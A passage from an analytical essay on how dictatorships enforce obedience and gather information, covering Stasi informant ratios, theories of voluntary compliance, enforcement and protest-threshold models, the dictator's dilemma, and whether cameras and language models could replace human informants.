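The Stasi's record is mixed in the same way. Strikes and other collective protests by workers almost disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, which Gieseke attributes to steady repression. But people could complain about wages, prices and shortages, and even tell political jokes, without much risk. In the 1960s, hostile graffiti appeared in the village of Dabel, once on the local policeman's house. The Stasi failed for years to find the culprits, although its officers were convinced that the villagers knew who had done it,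 and a historian has since identified 46 informants among them.

Gieseke rejects the idea of total surveillance. He thinks the Stasi protected the regime effectively against direct threats but damaged the economy by driving out engineers and managers with Western contacts, and that by the 1980s it was growing to make up for faded belief in communism. His figures are also consistent with a large informant network helping to keep the regime stable, because the number of informants peaked in the mid-1970s, when the regime was at its most stable. But the regime's stability may instead have allowed it to maintain such a large network.

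The effects of the spying outlasted the East German state. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared counties where the Stasi had spied more or less intensively, using differences between the regional administrations that ran the spying. After reunification, people in the more heavily spied-on counties trusted each other and public institutions less, earned less, and were more exposed to unemployment. A ruler may not mind the distrust, since it makes organising against him harder, but he would also collect less tax because people earn less.

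### Making the ratios comparable

Before comparing one country's ratio with another's, an analyst should work through the following steps.

1. Choose one date for both the headcount and the population, and never mix a single year's total with everyone who ever served.
2. Decide which task to compare, such as watching and arresting opponents inside the country, and remove staff who did something else. Bodyguards, border troops and foreign spies are the usual candidates.
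3. Add people from other organisations who did the same task, such as ordinary police with a political section or party officials who reported on their neighbours.
4. Separate officers from informants, and count only informants who delivered something in the past year, if the records allow it.
5. Note what the ruler received without employing anyone for it, including tips from the public, cooperation from local notables and protection by a foreign army.
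6. Give the result as a range, with the definition beside each end.

The table below shows how the Stasi's 1989 ratio changes with the definition used. The last two rows assume that half of the staff who weren't soldiers worked directly on surveillance, roughly as in Perleberg and Gransee. That share is an illustration, since central departments may have differed.

| Who counts | People | Inhabitants per person |
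|---|---|---|
| All staff and all 189,000 informants | 280,000 | 59 |
| All staff and 173,000 informants | 264,000 | 62 |
| Staff without soldiers, and 109,281 informants | 187,000 | 88 |
| Surveillance staff, and 109,281 informants | 148,000 | 111 |
| Surveillance staff only | 39,000 | 421 |

Each of these rows is correct, but they differ by a factor of seven. Counting the same kinds of staff also changes comparisons between countries. Without soldiers, the Stasi had one employee for every 210 people. The KGB without its border troops had one for every 1,000, so the Stasi had about five times as many employees per person, while the popular ratios imply more than thirty times as many. The prewar Gestapo had one for every 9,600, so the Stasi had about 45 times as many per person. Most of that gap remains unless the analyst can estimate how many police, party officials and private citizens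 helped the Gestapo.

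## Estimating how much obedience needs no enforcing

Enforcement ratios in past states differed so widely partly because some rulers had much more to enforce than others. Most Germans in the 1930s obeyed the government without ever meeting one of the Gestapo's 7,000 staff. The American rule of 20 to 25 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants was meant for places where many people refuse to obey. To work out how many enforcers a ruler needs, an analyst has to know how many people would obey without them. Hume attributed that obedience to opinion, but he didn't say how to measure it or what would make it disappear.

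### Paying because others pay

The political scientist Margaret Levi studied this question through taxes in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), which covers cases from republican Rome to modern Australia. Taxes make a good test because, as *Voluntary Tax Compliance* points out, nearly every citizen has to decide how honestly to pay them. Levi assumes that rulers want as much revenue as they can get. Taking it by force is expensive, so they try to create what she calls *quasi-voluntary compliance*, in which people choose to pay but know the state may punish them if they refuse.

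In Levi's account, people make this choice when they trust the ruler to keep his side of the bargain and expect others to pay too. Suppose a village needs a $10,000 bridge and each of its 100 households would gladly pay $100 for it. A household may still refuse if it expects the headman to steal the money or half the neighbours to pay nothing. Punishing those who don't pay can therefore make the others more willing to pay. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, conclude that fear of being caught may play a role, but that the belief that the state will catch others who cheat matters more.

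Britain, for example, got its first income tax only once citizens believed that the money would reach the public treasury and not private pockets. In Australia in the 1970s, workers whose employers withheld tax from their pay protested against a system that let the well-off evade tax easily. These workers had little chance to cheat, so they can't have been complaining about their own risk of punishment. Levi and colleagues also analysed interviews from 2005 with 23,151 people in 18 African countries. People who thought their government trustworthy and fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. This evidence is weaker because people were only reporting their own willingness, and someone who likes the government may answer every question favourably.

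Levi later extended the argument to conscription, which demands much more of people than money. Canada introduced it in 1917 despite opposition from most French speakers, many of whom thought the government had broken its promises to them. More than nine in ten of the roughly 400,000 men in the first group liable for service applied for exemption, and only about 24,000 conscripts had reached the front in France by the end of the war. This supports Levi's view that a state struggles to raise an army from people who don't consent. But exemption applications were also very common in the English-speaking provinces, so mistrust between the two communities can't be the whole explanation.

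For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone about more ordinary rules, and about half of them again a year later. They described their own behaviour, their views of the police and courts, and how likely they thought punishment was. In *Obeying the Law in America* (2001), Tyler reports that people's sense of right and wrong had the strongest effect on whether they obeyed, followed by their belief that the authorities were entitled to obedience, with the risk of punishment last. Fair treatment mattered so much to people that they were often angry when a Chicago court dismissed their traffic cases without a hearing, although they paid no fine.

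### The case for coercion

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of the opposing view in *Leviathan* (1651): "covenants, without the sword, are but words". On this view, trust between citizens depends on the ability to punish.

The best evidence comes from places where enforcement suddenly disappeared. When Montreal's police went on strike on 7 October 1969, people looted about a hundred shops and robbed several banks before soldiers and provincial police restored order. Tax compliance also varies with enforcement. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people fail to report only about 1% of their wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but more than half of the income that nobody else reports. Compliance differs this much under the same government, and with much the same sense of civic duty, depending on how easily the government can check. Levi and colleagues themselves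 cite research that attributes lower tax evasion in Chile than in Argentina to the strength and independence of Chile's tax administration.

Fear also works on people who dislike the government. Hassan, Mattingly and Nugent (2022), in *Political Control*, review an experiment in Zimbabwe in which making dissidents feel afraid made them more pessimistic about success and so less willing to act against the regime. They also cite a study of Ukraine, where people in the areas that suffered most in the famine of the 1930s were least willing to support groups opposed to Moscow. Conscription also raised armies. About 2.5 million men volunteered for the British army before conscription began in 1916, and roughly as many joined under it.

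These examples are weaker evidence against Levi than they look. Most people in Montreal stayed at home and stole nothing, though one night can't show what they would have done after a year without police. American taxpayers still report nearly half of the income that nobody else reports to the tax authority. The authority audits well under 1% of individual returns, and a cheat who repays the tax with a 75% fraud penalty loses $1.75 for each dollar evaded. Even with a 1% chance of an audit, the expected cost of evading a dollar is less than two cents. A purely selfish taxpayer who knew these odds would report none of that income. Some taxpayers may be honest only because they overestimate the odds. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, thinks most systems of punishment rely on such overestimates.

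Tyler's ranking is also compatible with what happened in Montreal. He compares people who live under the same police and asks why some obey more than others. If nearly everyone thinks the chance of punishment for shoplifting is between 10% and 20%, differences in that belief can't explain much of the difference in their behaviour, but abolishing the police could still change that behaviour a great deal. The same applies to a statistic he often cites, that differences in perceived risk explain about 5% of the variation in Americans' drug use.

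The coercive view must also explain why the police punish anyone. *Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021) observes that traffic police fine speeding drivers because the police themselves fear punishment. As with the tyrant's guards, the threat lasts only while the police expect each other to carry it out.

### How many enforcers a threat takes

The economist Gary Becker treated crime as a rational choice, and *A dynamical systems analysis of criminal behavior* traces a whole field of economics to his work. In the simplest version, a person breaks a rule unless the chance of punishment times the penalty is at least as large as the gain. If *g* is the gain, *F* the penalty and *p* the chance of punishment, the person obeys when

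*pF* ≥ *g*,

so the state needs *p* to be at least *g*/*F*. When the penalty is ten times the gain, it must be able to punish one violator in ten.

Let *N* be the number of inhabitants, *t* the share who would break the rule if they expected to get away with it, and *c* the number of cases that one enforcer can handle in a year. If each person has one chance a year to break the rule, the number of enforcers the ruler needs is

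*Nt*(*g*/*F*) / *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 16.4 million people, as East Germany did in 1989, and that each enforcer can handle 50 cases a year, about one a week. If 1% of the population would like to break the rule, that is 164,000 people. The state must be able to punish a tenth of them, or 16,400, which takes 328 enforcers. If everyone would like to break it, the ruler needs 32,800 enforcers, so losing the population's consent means he needs 32,472 more.

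If the threat works, nobody breaks the rule and these enforcers punish nobody, but the threat would not be credible without them. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) show in *The dynamics of deterrence* that raising the chance of punishment can therefore reduce the amount of punishment a state inflicts. So a country with few political prisoners may have either a contented population or a police force whose threats are very credible.

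People's behaviour depends on how likely they think punishment is. In one study of a publicised crackdown on drunk driving, offences fell at first but returned to their earlier level once the public realised the real risk was still low. Tyler also reports an estimate that a risk below about 30% has little effect on behaviour. If that is right, the state must be able to punish three violators in ten, and the ruler needs 984 enforcers if 1% of people are tempted to disobey and 98,400 if everyone is. A harsher penalty can't easily make up for a low risk, contrary to what the formula suggests, because people respond much less to the severity of punishment than to its likelihood.

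### Estimating the share who would obey anyway

The formula depends heavily on *t*, which nobody can observe directly. An analyst can see how many people kept obeying when enforcement lapsed, such as during a police strike or a year when the government stopped collecting a fee. An analyst can also compare a duty that is easy to check with a similar one that isn't, such as paying American tax on wages, which employers report, and on income that nobody else reports. For military service, the number of volunteers before conscription began roughly indicates how many would serve willingly.

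Each method has a bias. Habit keeps people obeying for a while after enforcement stops, so a short gap in enforcement makes *t* look too small. Volunteers may enlist because they expect to be conscripted anyway, or because their neighbours would shame them if they didn't. The analyst should therefore give a range for *t*.

The range should also be estimated separately for each rule. Hardly anyone needs a police officer to stop them from committing murder, but Tyler notes that Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, was hard to enforce because much of the public saw nothing wrong with drinking. A ruler who bans little beyond what people already condemn can manage with a small force. If he then bans emigration, as East Germany did, *t* for the new rule may be very large, even though his subjects are otherwise the same.

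Enforcement can change *t*. Some economists and psychologists argue that threats crowd out people's own reasons for obeying, and that a parent fined for arriving late at a nursery, for example, may come to see the fine as a price. Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, found signs of this in Germany, especially among people with little trust in government. But thirty years after reunification, people who had lived under East German coercion objected less to enforced measures than West Germans did. Her data measure support for the policies, which may differ from compliance. A ruler who starts to coerce a free population might at first need more enforcers than the formula gives, and fewer once the people who remember life before coercion have died.

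### How violations swamp enforcement

When the number of enforcers is fixed, the chance of punishment depends on how many people break the rule. The 328 enforcers in the example can punish 16,400 people a year. If 164,000 people break the rule, each faces one chance in ten of punishment. If 328,000 do, the chance falls to one in twenty, the expected penalty is half the gain, and everyone who held back out of fear has a reason to join in. The same population with the same police can therefore settle into either near-universal obedience or near-universal disobedience. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a blog post on Kleiman and Kilmer's work, compares this to a classroom, where a teacher can easily deal with one child who throws spitballs, but not with seven at once while two others are fighting.

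Levi's conditions make the tipping sharper. Willing taxpayers pay partly because they expect others to pay, so visible cheating gives them a reason to stop, even if they never thought about the risk of punishment. So *t* rises while *N* stays the same, just as the enforcers are falling behind.

A small force can deter many people if everyone knows whom it will punish first. In an example from the blog post, Al and Bob can each pay $10 to obey a rule or risk a $15 penalty, and the authorities can punish only one of them. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of punishment and expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the $10 for obeying, so both break it. If the authorities announce that they will punish Al first, Al obeys. Bob would then certainly be punished for breaking the rule, so he obeys too. In theory this works for any number of people, because nobody wants to be the first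 violator in the announced order.

A government benefits from the same logic if it is known to arrest organisers before their followers, so the formula may overstate how many enforcers it needs. But the method requires everyone to know the order, and it fails if the person at the top of the list is willing to go to prison. The blog post cites HOPE, a Hawaiian probation programme, as evidence that the method works, though a later trial in four other American states didn't reproduce its results.

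People who don't mind prison matter because others follow them. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's *threshold* as the number or share of others who must join in before that person does. He imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, one person breaks a window and nobody follows, although the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter warns against inferring what people want from what a crowd does.

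People have thresholds partly because the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. If the police can arrest *K* people and *V* have turned out, each faces a *K*/*V* chance of arrest. A person joins when (*K*/*V*)*F* is less than *g*, that is, when *V* is greater than *K* × *F*/*g*. The table applies this to an invented city where the police can arrest either 200 or 220 protesters.

| Group | People | Penalty divided by gain | Joins when the crowd exceeds (200 arrests) | Joins when the crowd exceeds (220 arrests) |
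|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed opponents | 420 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Angry citizens | 800 | 2 | 400 | 440 |
| Sympathisers | 3,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Cautious citizens | 20,000 | 20 | 4,000 | 4,400 |

If the police can make 200 arrests, the 420 committed opponents are enough to bring out the angry citizens, which raises the crowd to 1,220. That brings out the sympathisers, for a total of 4,220, and then everyone else, for a total of 24,220. If the police can make 220 arrests, the protest stops at 420 people. An outside observer would see a national uprising in the first case and a tiny opposition in the second, but the only difference is 20 possible arrests. A ruler with just enough enforcers to keep order may therefore be close to losing control without any sign of it.

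### When one enforcer handles thousands of cases

Machines could change *c*, the number of cases each enforcer can handle. A traffic camera photographs a number plate, software finds the owner, and a clerk approves the fine, so one person can do work that used to take many patrols. Cameras also change what drivers expect. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* cites a survey in which 61% of people in American cities with cameras thought someone who ran a red light was likely to get a ticket, compared with 46% in cities without them. Iran has used cameras to enforce its dress code for women.

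The table shows how many enforcers the ruler in the first example needs if the penalty is still ten times the gain, with fractions rounded up.

| Share of people who would break the rule | 50 cases per enforcer | 500 cases | 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 328 | 33 | 4 |
| 10% | 3,280 | 328 | 33 |
| Everyone | 32,800 | 3,280 | 328 |

A ruler who loses everyone's consent still needs about a hundred times as many enforcers as one who keeps it. But with 5,000 cases per enforcer, he has to find only 324 more people instead of 32,472, so he can choose them far more carefully. If everyone wanted to break the rule, he would need 984 enforcers even with a required risk of 30%.

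The ruler also becomes much harder to overwhelm by mass disobedience. Those 328 enforcers can punish 1.64 million people a year, so the chance of punishment stays at one in ten even if the whole country breaks the rule. In the protest example, if the police could identify and punish 20,000 people afterwards, every threshold would be a hundred times higher and only the 420 committed opponents would turn out. Levi's argument that coercion is too expensive to replace consent would then be much weaker, at least for rules that a machine can check.

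The figure of 5,000 is plausible for fines, frozen bank accounts and cancelled travel permits, but much less so for prison. Each prisoner needs a cell, food and guards, and 1.64 million prisoners would be a tenth of the population. A small fine may be ten times the gain from running a red light, but most people value their right to leave the country at more than ten times that fine. The more people care about what the ruler forbids, the more he has to rely on punishments that take a lot of labour.

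Some people also don't calculate as the formula assumes. *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* presents a model in which people close to destitution do best to steal even when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, because a successful theft rescues them and punishment leaves them hardly worse off than they would otherwise be. Tyler adds that deterrence works better for crimes people commit for money than for those they commit in anger, and that threats do little to stop terrorism. A ruler who impoverishes or enrages his subjects may face more crimes of desperation and anger, even if cameras record them.

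### What punishment can't obtain

So far the formula has assumed that the state never punishes people who obey. Let *p*₁ be the chance of punishment for someone who disobeys and *p*₀ the chance for someone who obeys. Obeying then lowers the risk only by the difference, so the person obeys when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*F* ≥ *g*.

For a curfew, *p*₀ can be close to zero, because a camera can usually show whether someone was in the street. If *p*₁ is 10%, a penalty of ten times the gain is enough. Now suppose a ruler threatens to punish an engineer if her bridge design is poor. She has a 10% chance of punishment if she slacks, but still an 8% chance if she works hard, because she may be unlucky or have an inspector who doesn't understand her work. Working hard lowers the risk by only two percentage points, so the penalty has to be 50 times what she gains by slacking. If she is frightened, she might also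 sensibly copy an old design, because nobody gets into trouble for that.

This is why coercion can stop an act much more easily than it can obtain good work. Tyler cites a study in which rewards and sanctions both affected whether employees followed the rules, but mainly rewards affected how well they did their jobs. Trade unions exploit this difference when they "work to rule", doing only what the regulations require, so that output falls although no one has broken a rule. Similarly, fewer of the troops whose own side used violence against them fled, but they also showed less initiative.

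A ruler who relies on fear can therefore clear the streets with few people and still have badly run hospitals, factories and tax offices. He can pay for good work, but then he has only replaced consent with another expense. This matters more to him the more his revenue comes from skilled people. A ruler who lives on oil, or on machines that need few workers, can tolerate a lot of sullen obedience.

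Help from the public is also hard to compel, because nobody can punish a witness for keeping quiet without knowing that he was a witness. According to Tyler, people who think the police are entitled to their help are more likely to report crimes and identify suspects. Truthful reports are even harder to compel, because the person who makes a report is often the only one who knows whether it is true. Threatening him may teach him to say what the ruler wants to hear.

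## What a ruler needs to know, and why subjects hide it

A ruler who mostly hears what he wants to hear can lose track of how many people oppose him. This seems to have happened to Romania's communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu. On 21 December 1989 he condemned unrest in the city of Timișoara from a balcony in central Bucharest, speaking to a crowd that party officials had hastily gathered. In 1968 tens of thousands had cheered him in the same square when he denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. This time the crowd jeered, and video of the speech shows his shock. Four days later a firing squad shot him and his wife.

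Ceaușescu's network of informants may have been denser than East Germany's, but his informants apparently didn't warn him that the crowd would turn against him when he spoke in Bucharest in December 1989.

### Applause that nobody can trust

The economist Ronald Wintrobe named this problem the *dictator's dilemma* in his 1998 book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*. He argues that the more people fear a ruler, the less they dare to say anything that might displease him, and the less he knows about what they think, so a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid. His chapter on the dilemma opens with the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and some of their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded loudly, so he decided that only the Greeks really listened to music.

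The economist Timur Kuran had already used the same problem to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. He uses the term *preference falsification* for publicly expressing support that one doesn't privately feel. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he argues that people who come to dislike their government hide it as long as the opposition seems weak, and that it seems weak partly because they do. Everyone in a workshop of ten may despise the ruler while believing that the other nine admire him. If the visible opposition then grows slightly, perhaps after some trivial event, a government that looked unshakeable can fall.

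In an interview with Yascha Mounk for the online magazine Persuasion, Kuran gave the example of Lenin. A few weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution, though he had every reason to look for signs of one. So falsified preferences mislead a ruler's enemies as well as the ruler, which matters a great deal for how dangerous they are to him.

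### A model with numbers

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turn Wintrobe's argument into a model with a ruler and an opposition. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither side knows which. Both start with the belief that he is popular with probability *p*. Then both see the same public sign of his standing, such as the noise a crowd makes. A popular ruler always gets applause. An unpopular one gets it with probability *q*, which rises with repression, because more people find it safer to clap. After applause, the chance that he is popular is

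*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The ruler next decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising always keeps him in power but is expensive, though less so in a more repressive regime, which already has the forces on its payroll. The opposition then decides whether to challenge him. A challenge lowers its payoff by *k*, where holding power is worth 1, and succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and hasn't mobilised. If he hasn't mobilised, the opposition challenges him when it puts the chance that he is unpopular above *k*.

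Suppose *p* and *k* are both one third, and that 100 of 300 rulers are popular. Suppose also that a ruler who mobilises keeps a share *q* of the value of office, so that as *q* rises, fear grows and a ruler loses less by using force. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Chance that an unpopular ruler gets applause (*q*) | Popular rulers among those applauded | Value kept by mobilising | What happens after applause |
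|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 of 120 (83%) | 10% | The ruler doesn't mobilise and the opposition stays at home |
| 40% | 100 of 180 (56%) | 40% | The ruler doesn't mobilise and the opposition challenges him |
| 80% | 100 of 260 (38%) | 80% | The ruler mobilises and the opposition stays at home |

In the mildest regime, applause is usually sincere, and the opposition thinks there is only a 17% chance that the ruler is unpopular. This is too low to justify a challenge, so he is safe without doing anything. In the harshest regime, nobody believes the applause, but the ruler can mobilise so easily that he does it anyway.

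The trouble arises when *q* is between 25% and 50%. With *q* at 40%, a ruler who has heard applause can mobilise and keep 40% of the value of office for certain, or do nothing and have a 56% chance of keeping all of it. He gambles and does nothing. The opposition thinks there is a 44% chance that he is unpopular, so it gambles too. The 100 popular rulers survive. An unpopular ruler is worse off if the crowd applauds, because the 80 who hear applause fall, while the 120 who hear jeers mobilise and survive.

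This dangerous range exists only if the ruler's initial chance of being popular is low enough. In the example, it disappears when *p* is above about 57%.

Gehlbach and colleagues use Ceaușescu to illustrate a gamble that failed, but the fit is imperfect because mobilising never fails in their model. His troops had already shot protesters in Timișoara, and his forces fired on people in Bucharest after the speech. The army changed sides the next day. His shock is good evidence that years of applause had misled him, but better information might not have saved him once soldiers stopped obeying.

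### What the opposition believes

Wintrobe traced the danger to the ruler's ignorance. Gehlbach and colleagues show that the danger depends just as much on what the opposition believes. In the mildest regime, 20 of the applauded rulers wrongly believe they are popular, but they are safe because the opposition believes it too. A ruler in the middle range would also be safe if his opponents trusted the applause. More repression therefore doesn't always make a ruler less secure. In the example, all 300 rulers survive with *q* at 10% and at 80%, but only 220 survive at 40%.

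A ruler in the middle range therefore needs a sign of support that his opponents will believe, and an election he could lose may provide one. With *q* at 40%, his best plan is to hold an election that a popular ruler always wins and to rig it just often enough that 50 of the 80 unpopular rulers win too. Two thirds of the 150 winners are then popular, which is barely enough to deter the opposition from challenging them. The election raises a ruler's chance of surviving after applause from 56% to 83%. If all 80 unpopular rulers won, a win would no longer show whether a ruler was popular, and the opposition would challenge every winner.

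The other 30 lose their elections and then lose power. Gehlbach and colleagues name Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile as dictators who had to step down after losing a vote. But the plan works only if the ruler can commit in advance, for example by letting observers into some cities or a real opponent onto the ballot. A losing ruler has a reason to break that commitment on election night, and opponents who expect him to will ignore his victories. I expect this to rule out many of the regimes that could most use the plan, and it may be one reason the most repressive states rarely hold such elections.

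Elections can also change how repressive a ruler wants to be. Suppose he sets *q* himself, before he knows how people will react, and can push it no higher than 60%. His best choice is 50% with elections but only 25% without them, the highest level at which his opponents still believe applause. If he could reach 65%, he would choose 65% without elections but stay at 50% with them. The abstract of the article's published version, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2026), mentions only the first effect, that managing information can allow more repression. Which effect applies depends on how easily a ruler can build a repressive state, and nobody has measured that for a real country.

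An early version by Gehlbach and Luo, *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (2022), went further, claiming that the dilemma disappears if a dictator can adjust punishment to produce any level of self-censorship he likes. Few rulers have had that much control. They usually have to choose between tools that interfere with each other. For example, *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*, by Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, points out that censorship makes propaganda more convincing but blocks information the government needs when deciding whether to repress.

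### Finding out who the opponents are

The model covers only how unpopular a ruler is. He also needs to know who his opponents are and what his officials are hiding from him, and rulers have traditionally used different sources for each.

Informants, opened letters and tips from the public mainly identify opponents. They work best against people who meet, write or talk to someone who might report them. In April 1999, about 10,000 followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement gathered outside the Chinese leadership's compound in Beijing. They had organised by email and on online bulletin boards, and the security ministries didn't anticipate the gathering. Six years later, before a planned anti-Japanese demonstration, the Ministry of Public Security texted every mobile phone registered in Beijing to tell people to stay away, and the protest didn't happen. *Dictatorship and Information* (Dimitrov,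 2023) describes both events, and Dimitrov was in Beijing and received the message.

Informant networks have gaps where the state can't recruit. In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023), Dimitrov said that both Bulgaria and China failed to find enough informants among their ethnic minorities, who also sent in few complaints. Both governments fell back on repression and forced assimilation. So a ruler who knows little about a group may need more enforcers to control it.

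### Finding out how unpopular the ruler is

A ruler with a list of opponents still doesn't know how many other people would join them. In a country of millions, a ruler can't find out by visiting taverns in disguise at night to hear what people say, as the caliph Harun al-Rashid is supposed to have done. East German, Soviet and Bulgarian officials collected jokes about the regime, and Dimitrov found one Bulgarian report on people's dreams. Officials didn't know what to do with such material, since people may tell jokes just for fun.

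Dimitrov thinks that citizens' complaints were far more useful. People who know that the state is watching them may pretend to be loyal, but people who ask for a flat or an unpaid pension say what they want. They may exaggerate their need, though, and a complaint about a leaking roof doesn't show whether someone would join an uprising. Dimitrov expected the number of complaints to rise as the East European regimes approached collapse, but it fell because people had stopped expecting an answer. Officials at the time recognised this as a loss of trust. A fall in petitions in a dictatorship therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its citizens are content.

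Elections, protests and a freer press also reveal discontent, but they reveal it to everyone. In *Martin Dimitrov on 'Dictatorship and Information'*, Dimitrov told Marquis that communist rulers preferred channels only insiders could read, namely the party, the secret police, and journalists who wrote classified reports for officials. In the numerical example, if each of the 180 applauded rulers could learn through such a channel whether the applause was sincere, only the 80 unpopular ones would need to mobilise, and none would fall. Some unpopular rulers might still bluff by not mobilising, because opponents would come to read a lack of troops as a sign of confidence.

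### Finding out what officials are hiding

Officials have their own reasons to hide things. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took grain according to the reports, and tens of millions of people starved. The villagers knew the harvest was poor, but most of them weren't plotting against anyone, so a search for opponents wouldn't have revealed the shortage.

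A free local press can help a ruler learn how his officials perform, because a journalist doesn't owe his job to the official he writes about. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009), in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, argue that this is why some dictators allow one. A dictator who lives on taxes needs officials who do their jobs, whereas one who lives on oil can tolerate bad ones. Using data that follow countries over time, they found that media were less free in oil-rich economies, especially in non-democracies. This fits the argument, though an oil-rich ruler may also silence journalists because he has the money to do so.

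Rulers can also set agencies to report on each other. If two agencies each independently hide a failed harvest 30% of the time, both hide it only 9% of the time. But if both answer to the minister responsible for the harvest, the second agency adds nothing. A ruler who wants independent reports therefore needs more agencies, with more chiefs he must either trust or watch. Repression makes this harder, because rulers who fear for their lives choose loyal subordinates over competent ones. Egorov and Sonin argue that such rulers end up in an "informational bubble", where better-informed subordinates have no chance of stopping a bad decision.

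### When the ruler knows and falls anyway

Dimitrov argues that the dictator's dilemma can be solved. Communist regimes lasted longer on average than other dictatorships, and he thinks their information systems are part of the reason. East Germany's leaders had little warning of the workers' uprising in 1953. Thirty years later, the Stasi correctly predicted that the church-based peace movement could destabilise the country and that new groups would form around the environment and human rights, but it couldn't prevent either development.

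Kuran thinks the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, while Dimitrov says the governments saw them coming. Both may be right, because a secret police force can know that most people are unhappy without knowing how many others must protest before each of them would join. In Granovetter's example of a crowd in a square, changing one person's threshold turned a riot into a single broken window, and an opinion survey would not have detected the change. Dimitrov has strong evidence of what officials wrote candidly for one another, but it shows less clearly what the leaders believed.

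He adds that information is useful only to a ruler who can act on it. In the 1980s, Bulgaria's government knew in great detail how unpopular it was, but a failing economy left it little to give away. People had also lost so much of their fear that the government would have had to repress them in large numbers, and it lacked the forces to do so.

Todor Zhivkov, who had led Bulgaria for 35 years, knew that members of his Politburo were plotting against him, but they still removed him in November 1989. According to Matovski's (2024) review of Martin K. Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information*, the plotters dared to act only after reading security reports about growing discontent. In the terms of the model, the reports had gone to the opposition as well as to the ruler. Zhivkov could have kept them from his colleagues, but he would then have depended more on the few officers who wrote them,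 and nobody else could have noticed what they left out.

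## Judging whether machines can replace informants

If machines had gathered the information in Zhivkov's security reports, he could have kept it among fewer people. But whether machines can replace informants depends on everything informants did, which went well beyond reporting. The Stasi's informants passed on what people said in private, but some also joined opposition groups, steered them and set their members against each other. People also trusted each other less because anyone might be an informant. In 1990 East Germans learned that the leaders of two of their new democratic parties, Wolfgang Schnur and Ibrahim Böhme, had been informants.

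### Listening to private talk

Machines do best at reporting what people say. Suppose each of East Germany's 16.4 million inhabitants had written 500 words of messages a day. A quick reader might get through 100,000 words in a working day, so reading everything would have taken 82,000 people, nearly the Stasi's entire staff. A language model (software that processes and produces text) can sort the same messages without anyone reading them. It also handles context and sarcasm better than older filters that only searched for forbidden words.

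Some people are already trying to automate the work of informants. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in February 2025 that it had banned accounts whose users wanted help with a tool to scan Western social media for calls to protest about human rights in China. The users claimed that Chinese security services received the tool's reports. This shows that somebody wants such a tool, but not that it works.

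The state also has to get hold of the messages. China's government can, because it controls the country's networks and messaging apps. A government whose citizens use encrypted foreign apps may have to search their phones one at a time. People can also leave their phones at home and talk on a walk, where an informant could join them but a machine usually couldn't listen in.

Cameras record things neighbours keep to themselves. A camera outside the policeman's house in Dabel might have shown in one night who painted the graffiti that the Stasi investigated for years.

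### Joining groups and dividing them

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models post more than a thousand comments in a debating forum on Reddit, some under invented identities. The forum's users hadn't agreed to take part. According to the researchers, no user complained that a machine might be writing the comments.

Open forums are easy to join, but people who plan an illegal strike usually admit only someone a member already knows, and sooner or later they meet in person. A language model could correspond with hundreds of such groups at once, which no informant could do, but it would fail the first time a member asked to meet it.

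Police can instead use machines to find someone the target already trusts. In May 2017 police in Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where most Uyghurs live, detained an ethnic Kazakh woman over something in her data, and she may never have learned what it was. According to Made in China Journal's *Preventative Policing as Community Detention in Northwest China*, a scan of her phone then showed that she had been in contact with Gulbahar Jelilova, a Uyghur woman in Kazakhstan. Software found the connection, but the detainee phoned Jelilova herself, frightened and eager to please interrogators who wanted to capture people returning from abroad.

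Dividing a group is easier to automate if its members organise online, because language models can write large numbers of forged messages and quarrelsome posts. The tactic should work less well on people who know each other, since they can ask one another whether a message is real.

Distrust between friends is harder for machines to reproduce. A camera on a street corner gives nobody a reason to suspect a colleague, so digital surveillance may leave small circles of friends more intact than the Stasi did. It makes people cautious towards the state instead. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue from Chinese evidence that pervasive monitoring makes people regulate themselves and watch each other, but that the effect weakens as they get used to the monitoring and reassess the risks. The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The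 Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard might be watching any inmate at any moment. They argue that people censor themselves because they overestimate what the state can see, and that their fear can turn into anger once they see the system fail.

### Looking for one person in ten thousand

Once a state collects everything, someone has to pick out the few people who matter. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99% accurate and searches a population in which one person in 10,000 is a real threat. The illustrative figures below apply their example to a country the size of East Germany.

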